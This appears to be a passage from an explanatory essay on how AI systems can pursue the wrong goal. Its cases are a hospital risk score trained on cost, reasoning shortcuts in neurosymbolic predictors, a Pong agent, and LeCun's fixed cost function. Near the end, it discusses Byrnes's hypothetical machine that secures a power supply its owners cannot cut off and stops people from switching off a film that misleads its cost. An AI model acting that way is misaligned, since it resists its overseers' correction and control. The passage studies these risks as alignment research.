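|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model trained on chronic conditions flagged fewer of the most expensive patients, but the patients it flagged accounted for almost as much in avoidable costs. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by choosing that model, and could have done even better by using avoidable costs as the label.

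Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. In practice, the score largely determined the racial make-up of the programme, although UnitedHealth had described it as one of many pieces of information and the doctor's knowledge as the most important.

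### The label as a hand-written goal

A defender of hand-specified goals can reasonably count this case in their favour. People chose the label, just as they chose the 97th percentile. Anyone with access to the training code could find the label and change it without searching a network for a hidden goal.

The repair supports this reply. The score's maker repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the maker and the researchers were planning to build better health measures into a later version.

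Finding the fault took much longer. The earliest scores in the study date from 2013, about six years before its publication. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, but the standard test compared the score with cost, the label that caused the problem.

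That test could not have revealed it. Let R be the score, C later cost, and B and W the two groups. A check of whether

E[C | R, B] = E[C | R, W]

asks whether Black and White patients with equal scores have equal average costs. The algorithm roughly passed. It failed the same check with illness, H, in place of C, but somebody first had to suspect that illness and cost would give different answers. They also needed records of both, along with the scores, and outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial product.

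*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that each profession lacked part of the necessary knowledge. Data scientists may not have understood how unequal access to care affects spending, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. It also limits the claim that a hand-specified goal is easy to inspect, because someone can read the word "cost" in the code and still not know what ranking patients by cost will do.

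People also made two substitutions before training began. Health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and they assumed that these were the neediest patients. Developers then used cost as a proxy for need. Whoever chooses the label therefore sets part of the goal, even if the decision rule never changes. A correct label would not guarantee that a network learned the right concept, but this network learned the wrong quantity because its developers trained it to predict cost.

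After the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth that the discriminatory results were "unlawful in New York" and asked it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by contrast, claims that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. Whichever is right, legal oversight had not prompted anyone to check the label before the study.

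### Choosing labels in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made such checks easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same case. The method could identify the least biased of the three labels from the retraining experiment using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. People still had to propose the labels, so the method could not have found a better measure that nobody had recorded.

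Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the synthetic patient data that the original researchers released. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions and found no detectable error on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the converted score predicted 0.78 too few conditions among a third of the yearly patient records, mostly those of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many in the healthier groups.

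Black patients were more likely to be in the group whose illness the score underestimated, and within that group it underestimated their illness more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues also found a difference by sex, which a check by race would have missed. A model they trained on cost overestimated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73, while one trained on health showed no such gap. The commercial score had only a small gap between the sexes. These figures come from synthetic records and may not match the original patients exactly, but they show that fixing a label for one known disparity can leave others undetected.

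Health is not a perfect label either. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so counting diagnoses can also underestimate their need. The choice of inputs matters too, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines it using this case. Distance from a clinic, for example, might help a model predict spending while making its score a worse guide to illness.

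Some programmes still select patients by predicted cost. In December 2024, UCLA began using a cost model to choose Medicare Advantage patients for a care programme. Each month, UCLA randomly offers places to half of the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs and puts the rest on a waiting list. MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* lists reducing the use of care among the programme's aims, so cost may be close to the intended goal here. The trial can show whether the programme helps the people it selects, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs would have benefited more, because they never enter the trial.

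The person choosing the label may now be taking advice from an AI model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for several settings, including care management. They were testing a related problem, which arises because extra care may lower a patient's later costs. A model trained on everyone's recorded costs can therefore underestimate what patients who respond well to that care would cost without it. The code was supposed to predict costs without the extra care, for example by training only on people who had not enrolled in it.

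Without a hint, none of the 180 healthcare responses from the older models did this, and only 3 of 150 from the newer ones did. When the request explained how enrolment affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models succeeded about 99% of the time. Fewer than 1% of patients in the data had enrolled, so the mistake would probably have changed few predictions in that dataset. The experiment also used cost as the outcome to predict, so it did not test whether the models would question that label.

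Analysts may not question an outcome measure that an AI agent suggests. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure. An analyst who accepts such a suggestion still specifies the label by hand, but may not have considered what goal the label creates.

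## Neurosymbolic systems that give the right answers with the wrong concepts

The hospital's score went wrong because its developers chose a label that measured the wrong thing. A correct label can also cause problems if it contains too little information about the concepts a system should learn. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in neurosymbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with hand-written logic. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a few named concepts, like "pedestrian" and "red light". The logic, which training never changes, derives an answer from those concepts.

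Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) write in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that this design is attractive because its answers comply with the written rules and people can read its concepts and reuse them in other tasks. But reading or reusing a concept named "pedestrian" only makes sense if it detects pedestrians.

### Learning concepts from the final answer

Many neurosymbolic predictors learn their concepts without labels for them. Recording whether a human driver stopped in each frame of a dashcam video is fairly easy, but labeling every pedestrian and traffic light is much more work. Researchers therefore often train the network through the logic, comparing the final answer with the correct one and adjusting the network until the two agree.

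DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, works with probabilities. For an image x, the network gives each possible combination of concepts c a probability p(c | x). The logic then gives the probability of an answer y:

p(y | x) = Σ over c of p(y | c) p(c | x)

In the simplest case, p(y | c) is 1 if the rules derive y from c, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers as probable as possible.

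Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In an example from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues' *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If it treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. Swapping the two values leaves that result unchanged. The training example specifies only that the car should stop, so training on it doesn't favor either assignment, even if the frame shows a pedestrian in front of a green light.

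### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong link between concepts and the world that still gives the right answers in training. Marconato and colleagues define it formally. Let θ be the network's weights, L(θ) the average log-probability of the correct answers in training, and G the true concepts. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

L(θ) = max over θ′ of L(θ′), and p_θ(C | x) differs from p*(G | x).

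The first condition distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. An ordinary mistake lowers L, so better training can remove it, but a network with a shortcut already has the highest possible L.

The same paper shows how to count the shortcuts that a set of rules allows, assuming that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines one answer. Let α be a mapping from the true concepts g to the reported ones, and let β be the function by which the logic turns concepts into an answer. A mapping gives perfect answers if

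β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training.

The driving rule covers four kinds of scene. On an empty road with no red light, the car should go, and only the report "neither" makes it go. The other three scenes contain a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car should stop. Any of the reports "pedestrian", "red light" and "both" makes it stop, so three reports give the right answer for each of these scenes. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from scenes to reports that always give the right answer. In one of them, every report is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

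This count assumes a joint extractor, a network that can use the whole image to decide each concept. It also assumes that all four scenes occur in training, so more examples of them can't reduce the count, but leaving a scene out increases it. If no training frame shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can output any concepts for that scene, and 36 mappings fit the data. In nine of them, the car drives through a red light while a pedestrian is crossing.

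The number also grows quickly with the number of concepts. If a stop sign is added as a third reason to stop, seven of the eight possible scenes have seven acceptable reports each, which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, swapping the two concepts in the rule "pedestrian or red light" never changes an answer.

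### A new rule for ambulances

Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the learned concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the network has swapped the two concepts.

| What is there | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
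| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light | pedestrian | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car made no mistakes under the ordinary rule, but the ambulance drives at a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light and waits at red lights when nobody is there. The new rule is correct and the logic applies it correctly, but the ambulance's effective objective is to stop for red lights and ignore pedestrians.

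The swap is one of 15 mappings, out of 27, that would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight would be safe but would make it stop unnecessarily at a red light. The other four would give the right action in every scene. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because training may find some mappings more easily than others.

This weakens a main argument for hand-specified goals, which is that people can read and change them. An engineer who edits a rule about pedestrians changes how the car treats whatever the network has learned to report as a pedestrian. The shortcut also makes the car's explanations misleading, because a car that stops for a pedestrian will give a red light as its reason. Similarly, a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only scenes in which the network reports one.

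The usual test for a false belief would not have exposed the problem before the rule changed either. If engineers had entered the correct concepts by hand, the ordinary car would have behaved the same way. To find the error, they would have had to compare the car's concepts with the scene.

Swapping two concepts may do no harm if nobody changes the rule or reuses the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes an agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. An agent that confuses the names of the two objects can do this as well as one that doesn't, because both objects play the same role in the task. The confusion matters only when somebody gives the agent a task in which the objects' roles differ.

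### Sums that do not identify their digits

Arithmetic gives a simpler, easily tested example. A network takes two handwritten digits and outputs a number for each, and the logic adds them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* starts with only two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

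Even if the network reads each digit separately, there are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 mappings fit these examples. Well-chosen extra examples can rule out the wrong ones. If two 5s make 10, the network has to read 5 as 5 and therefore 4 as 4, which leaves six mappings. Adding an example in which a 5 and a 3 make 8 fixes 3 and therefore 2, so only the correct mapping remains.

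If the training data includes every pair of digits, a network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts, because a pair of 7s adds up to 14 only if the network reads each one as 7. A network that reads both digits together still has many. For example, it could swap the two digits, which never changes their sum.

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on all possible pairs of digits, until each kind had produced 30 networks with nearly perfect answers. Between 82.9% and 100% of the networks learned a shortcut when they processed the digits jointly, but none did when they processed each digit separately.

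Processing each digit separately did not ensure that the systems learned the right digits when the training data left out most pairs. In another experiment, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could then swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. For instance, it could read a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7, because 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. The three systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums, but no higher than 0.3 on the digits.

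### When the concepts have labels

Reasoning shortcuts arise when a network learns its concepts from the logic's final answer. If people label every concept in every combination, a network that reproduces the labels must have learned the correct mapping. The recognisers in many household robots learned what "cup" means from labelled objects or captioned pictures, rather than from whether an errand succeeded. They can still mistake one object for another, but reasoning shortcuts don't cause those mistakes.

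The difference also appears in real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam frames with 21 concepts and four possible actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The entropy term in the table is an extra training objective that encourages the network to use all the values of its concepts.

| What the network trained on | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
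|---|---|---|
| actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| actions and concept labels, with an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts can't fully explain the low score of 39.4, since networks trained with concept labels reached only about 60. Some of the labels were poor, and in many frames annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The 21-point gap between training on actions alone and adding concept labels is a better measure of how much leaving the concepts unlabelled lowers the score. In some cases, the network trained on actions alone used a single combination of concepts for all the different reasons for an action.

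The labels also lowered the score for actions by about three points, so a developer who compared these systems only by how well they chose actions would have picked one with much worse concepts.

Labelling is expensive, and in the worst case it has to cover every combination of concepts, since a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, although many never occur on a road. A large pretrained model could supply the labels more cheaply, but its mistakes would end up in the training data.

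### Cheaper ways to rule out shortcuts

The table compares remedies on the driving rule, showing how many of the 27 mappings remain if each remedy works perfectly and all four scenes occur in training.

| Remedy | Mappings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| reconstructing the scene from the reported concepts | 6 | a second network that can redraw the scene |
| labelling pedestrians only | 4 | a pedestrian label for every frame |
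| training on ordinary and emergency driving together | 4 | correct actions for emergency driving |
| labelling both concepts | 1 | two labels for every frame |
| recognising each concept from its own part of the image | 1 | a way to find those parts |

Reconstruction adds a second network that must recover the scene from the concepts. It can't do so if two scenes produce the same report, so each scene needs its own report. There are six ways to match the three stopping scenes to their three reports, and one of them is the swap. Reconstruction therefore stops a network from merging concepts but not from swapping their names. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a complicated background.

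Labelling only pedestrians leaves four mappings, the same four that give the right actions under the emergency rule. When somebody is crossing, the network may still report a red light that isn't there, but neither rule lets the car drive on then anyway. People who know which distinction matters most can therefore avoid much of the danger by labelling that one concept.

Training on both rules at once eliminates the same mappings without concept labels, because the correct actions in an emergency reveal whether a pedestrian is present. The extra task has to be chosen well, since some tasks eliminate more mappings than others. With the two digit sums above, also asking whether the first digit is larger reduces the 60 mappings to 15. Asking for the product instead reduces them to four. These four remain because the order of two numbers affects neither their sum nor their product, so 4 and 5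 can trade places, as can 2 and 3. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* incorrectly states that sums and products together leave only the correct mapping in this example.

Marconato and colleagues tested the remedy on a different set of digit pairs. Networks that learned only sums scored 0 on the digits, those that learned only products scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both scored between 98.3 and 99.8.

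Separate processing also leaves only the correct mapping. If the pedestrian concept can depend only on people and the red-light concept only on traffic lights, a scene with a lone pedestrian forces the network to report a pedestrian. But in a photograph of a street, a detector must first find the people and the lights, and finding the people is most of the task of recognising pedestrians.

Engineers can sometimes remove a symmetry by adding a rule. A traffic light can't be red and green at once, so a network that labels a pedestrian as a red light will break that rule whenever somebody crosses in front of a green light. This fix takes little effort if the training data includes such frames and the network recognises green lights correctly. It wouldn't work for digit sums, because adding a rule would change the meaning of addition.

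*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that reconstruction and entropy terms fail on harder tests, and proposes labelling a few typical examples of each concept instead. The network then has to place new images near the examples they resemble. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling does, provided images of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's representation. The method did not remove every shortcut from the BDD-OIA driving task.

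Combinations of remedies often worked better than single ones, but not for every system. On the digit pairs that were all even or all odd, adding concept labels and an entropy term raised DeepProbLog's digit score from 0.1 to 88.0. The same combination raised the score of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.3 to 98.6, but a third system reached only 41.5.

### An added assumption about order

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, reported a way to use background knowledge that need not always hold. They multiply the probability of each combination of concepts c by

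exp(−β Σ over j of λ_j v_j(c)),

where v_j(c) measures how far c violates assumption j, λ_j is the weight of that assumption, and β sets the strength of all of them. With β = 1 and λ = 2, a combination that fully violates one assumption keeps about 14% of its original weight. A strict rule would have ruled it out completely.

They tested this on digit sums. The sum doesn't determine which digit is on the left, so a network can swap the two positions. The researchers built the data with a fixed order and gave their system that order as an assumption. They counted a run as nearly correct if its concept F1 was above 85. The table converts their scores to the 100-point scale.

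| System | F1, network alone | F1, network with logic and assumptions | Nearly correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Hoehndorf's | 49.8 | 91.5 | 9 of 10 |
| The same assumptions as strict rules | 26.7 | 25.7 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepProbLog, adapted | 21.5 | 22.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer, adapted | 21.3 | 20.8 | 0 of 10 |
| BEARS, with one network | 21.5 | 21.0 | 0 of 10 |

The new system could recover the right concepts in nearly every run, but the network on its own still got many of them wrong. Anyone who reused only the network in another task would get the lower score. The improvement also depended on the ordering assumption. Without it, the network's score fell from 49.8 to 26.0, even though the system kept its other assumptions.

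On a simplified driving task with six concepts, the same method beat the best rivals only slightly, with a concept F1 of 36.2 against 33.0. A network with full concept labels reached 45.6. All the systems chose correctly between stopping and going about 77% of the time, so their accuracy on that choice was almost no guide to the quality of their concepts.

An added assumption can also be wrong. When the researchers deleted assumptions at random, the system's concepts gradually got worse. When they added an assumption that favoured a shortcut, increasing that assumption's weight moved the system towards the shortcut. Like Uber's rule that bicycles follow their lane, an assumption about order helps only where it is true.

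### Warning about the shortcuts that remain

If engineers can't remove every shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. BEARS, a method that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes, trains several networks and encourages them to learn different concepts that all give the right answers. One network might report pedestrians as red lights, and another might report red lights as pedestrians. The average of their predictions is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, because the networks agree on those.

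A single network usually can't express this uncertainty because it treats its concepts as independent. Suppose it detects that the car should stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Then the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the car has only a 75% chance of stopping. Training penalises this, and the network improves its score by becoming confident about at least one concept, even if it is the wrong one.

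In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, BEARS with three networks had an average gap of 0.184 between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.33 to 0.35 for the other systems without concept labels. Its concepts were no better than theirs, with an F1 of 29.1, but its confidence was a better guide to when to distrust them. People could also use its uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. BEARS requires training several networks, usually five to ten. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others.

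### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Readable concepts have also exposed a fault that would have been hard to find in an ordinary network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes concept-bottleneck agents trained on nine Atari games. Such agents must choose their actions using a small set of named concepts instead of the raw image. A detector lists the objects on the screen, hand-written functions calculate relations such as distance and speed, and a trained policy uses these to choose an action. The researchers then convert the policy into a decision tree that people can read.

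In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent was mostly ignoring the ball and lining up its paddle with its opponent's. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

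To check this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the agent and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of what mattered to the ordinary networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem.

The concept-bottleneck agent was easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, and the new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. It averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before the correction, so the agent had not needed the opponent's position to play well.

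This is good evidence for explicit concepts, but the agent differed from a neurosymbolic predictor in two ways. Its policy was learned rather than hand-written, so it could acquire the wrong goal in the same way as the CoinRun agents. Its concepts were also almost perfect, because the detector read the objects' positions from the game's memory. The agent had the ball's true position and did not use it, so its failure was not caused by a false belief about where the ball was.

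*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that systems that learn both their concepts and their rules can have far more shortcuts than systems with fixed rules. Even accurate concept labels don't guarantee that such a system learns the right rules, as the Pong agent illustrates. A hand-written rule to follow the ball would have prevented the agent's failure, provided the concept "ball" referred to the ball.

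The named concepts also made it easy to give the agents new goals. In the game Kangaroo, agents earned more by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the kangaroo's child, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the child. The agents then completed the level. In a skiing game, the researchers first based the reward on the distance to a pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. In both games, the concepts were accurate and the problem was a goal people had written.

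The researchers also simulated detection errors by omitting 5% of objects and slightly misplacing the others, and most of the agents coped well. But these errors were random, whereas in a reasoning shortcut a concept consistently refers to the wrong thing. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents a later design that learns object detection without labels. If such a detector labeled the opponent's paddle "ball", the decision tree would appear to follow the ball, and removing the object called "opponent" would not correct the mistake. Making the opponent invisible would still reveal it, because that test doesn't depend on concept names.

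## A fixed cost function on a learned world model: LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for general AI uses a fixed cost function in place of the written rules found in neurosymbolic predictors. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine that would learn how the world works, mostly by observing it, and choose its actions by planning. LeCun calls it a position paper and expects that getting such a machine to work will probably take many years.

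### Which parts learn

| Module | What it does | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | turns sensor data into a latent state | learned |
| World model | predicts how actions will change the latent state | learned |
| Intrinsic cost | scores how bad a state is at that moment | fixed |
| Critic | predicts later values of the intrinsic cost | learned |
| Actor, when planning | searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | a search procedure |
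| Actor, when reacting | copies the planner's choices without planning | learned |
| Configurator | sets subgoals and adjusts the other modules to the task | meant to learn, by a method not yet specified |

A short-term memory also stores states and their costs.

To plan, the machine encodes its sensor data x as a latent state, s[0] = Enc(x). The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. It carries out the first action or two of the best sequence it finds, then plans again from new sensor data.

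The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)

Each IC_i is a drive that people build in. In LeCun's examples, extreme heat, low energy reserves and wielding dangerous tools have a high cost, while standing up (for a legged robot) and perceiving joy in nearby humans have a low cost. He writes that these drives must not change through learning or outside modification, so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour.

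The TC_j terms belong to the critic, so learning is not confined to perception even in this design. LeCun himself writes that, unlike in classical control, "the world model and the cost function are learned". In its simplest form, the critic's training minimises

(IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ))²,

the squared difference between its score for a state at time τ and the intrinsic cost after a delay δ. The machine needs such forecasts because simulating far ahead is expensive. Suppose a robot simulates ten seconds ahead, and a plan would do harm only after a minute. The intrinsic cost can't register that harm during planning, so only the critic can make the plan score badly. If the robot's charger always stood beside a blue door in training, the critic may learn to give blue doors a low cost, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right. The fixed cost would supply the data to correct this later,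 once the robot had run out of power beside the wrong door.

The reactive part of the actor is a trained policy that does not use the cost function when choosing an action, so it can misgeneralise like any other trained policy.

The configurator could also change the goal, because it sets the weights u_i. If it sets the weight of a safety term to zero, that term has no effect, even though its formula is unchanged. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the machine's drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He suggests adjusting only the weights of the intrinsic cost and giving the critic more flexibility, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

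### Guardrails in the optimisation

LeCun's case for safety rests on the planning step. His *World Models* (2026), slides for a lecture at Brown University, describes a machine that searches for actions that accomplish a task, and states that "Guardrail objectives implement safety constraints". In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". Developers use fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, to make large language models (LLMs) behave. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun objects that fine-tuning can cover common questions but always leaves many rarer ones on which the model may fail.

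A planner with guardrails would have real advantages over a network whose goals nobody can look up. A guardrail would apply to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations nobody foresaw. Engineers could also add one without retraining a policy, and the planner would use it immediately. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told his audience that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous.

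How much a guardrail guarantees depends partly on its form. If it is a cost, the planner minimises

T(ŝ) + λG(ŝ),

where ŝ is the predicted outcome, T the task cost, G the guardrail cost and λ its weight. Suppose that carrying boiling water past a child saves 5 points of task cost and has a guardrail cost of 1. With λ = 3 the robot takes the shortcut, and with λ = 10 it goes round. A strict limit on G would rule out the shortcut at any price. LeCun's slides draw guardrails as costs, but also describe actions as "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a limit.

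In either form, the guardrail scores a latent state predicted by a learned model. Like a safety layer in a car, it can only prevent harm that appears in its input, so the long tail that LeCun finds in fine-tuning can reappear in the world model.

### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI (advanced machine intelligence) Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, Tech Times reports in *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems and lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among their uses. In September 2026 its vice president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

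The planning systems in LeCun's slides are much simpler than the 2022 design. In one of them, DINO-WM, the user gives the goal as a picture. The system encodes the picture as a target state and searches for actions whose predicted final state is close to it. LeCun's diagram of this planner includes the distance to the target but no guardrail, critic or configurator. The slides also present planning results for LeWorldModel, a newer world model, though Tech Times reports that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle found that current models are still brittle.

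According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. A better picture would reduce false beliefs, but people would still have to write the intrinsic cost.

### Drives that conflict with control

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write the cost function LeCun proposes. He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives on LeCun's list. An agent with almost any goal can pursue it better if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents others from changing its goal, so agents with different goals tend to seek these same things. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental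 convergence. For example, a machine with a cost for low battery charge may predict that its owners will not always recharge it. Plans that persuade them to do so, or that secure a power supply they can't cut off, then have a lower predicted cost.

Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes doubts that would be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. He also thinks treating the machine well wouldn't solve the problem. Most people return kindness because they have social motives as well as hunger and pain, and a machine would have social motives only if somebody built them in.

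Curiosity also causes a more ordinary difficulty. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes it as taking actions whose outcomes the machine can't predict confidently, so that it can correct its model. Those are also the actions for which a guardrail's forecast of harm is least reliable. This matters even for a robot that isn't very intelligent. Its engineers can limit where it experiments, but then it learns less.

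### A trained classifier inside the fixed cost

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant. Joy can't be read from a sensor the way a battery's charge can, so Byrnes reconstructs how engineers might build this drive, while acknowledging that LeCun may have had something else in mind. In his version, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby humans feel joy, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the answers, freeze it and place it inside the intrinsic cost.

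The cost would then be fixed in that it no longer changes, but training would have determined much of its content. Waymo's damage score for the utility pole may have been of this kind.

Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and in their delirium they praise it constantly. The frozen network might give this scene the highest scores for joy, praise and company, and detect no pain. Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily choose this plan, since the critic might never have learned to favour it, but he argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

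He identifies two places where the machine has to generalise beyond its training. The frozen network must score scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the machine has tried. Both are harder than ordinary generalisation because the planner searches for whatever scores best. In a milder example, the machine gets a good score from watching films of happy people because the network scores filmed people as if they were real. It then edits its own films and finds that certain odd textures improve the score further. The network's scores for these textures are badly wrong, but the machine will keep producing them.

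The test of supplying correct information gives a different result here than it does for the football camera at Inverness. The machine's world model may already represent the film as a film, and supplying that fact would change nothing because the frozen network would still give the film a good score. By this test the fault is goal misalignment, even though it began as a recognition error. If the machine can also predict that people will switch the film off, plans that stop them will score better, so it may act to preserve the error.

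Byrnes considered penalising plans that are too unlike anything in training. He finds the idea promising but can't see how to do it without also preventing the machine from learning and inventing things. He does think this kind of design gives engineers more ways to intervene, because they know which part is the world model, which is the critic, and how each one learns. If they could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could check directly which plans it favours, without relying on a perfect intrinsic cost.

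### A fixed formula whose inputs change

One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input, not raw video. This matches LeCun's paper, where the cost module scores the output of perception or of the world model. Latent states might make the film example less likely, because a good representation would probably distinguish a film from a room full of people. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the first generalisation problem, but not that it would remove it, and he thought it would make labelling harder. Unlike a video frame, a latent state is a list of numbers that people can't easily rate, and those numbers may depend on which aspect of a scene the machine is attending to.

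He also asked how the intrinsic cost could stay fixed while the latent states kept changing. Suppose a state is two numbers, the first for human distress and the second for the brightness of the room, and the cost is the first number. A distressed person in a dim room gives (0.9, 0.2) and a cost of 0.9. If further training swaps the two numbers, the same scene gives (0.2, 0.9) and a cost of 0.2. The unchanged formula now penalises bright rooms instead of distress.

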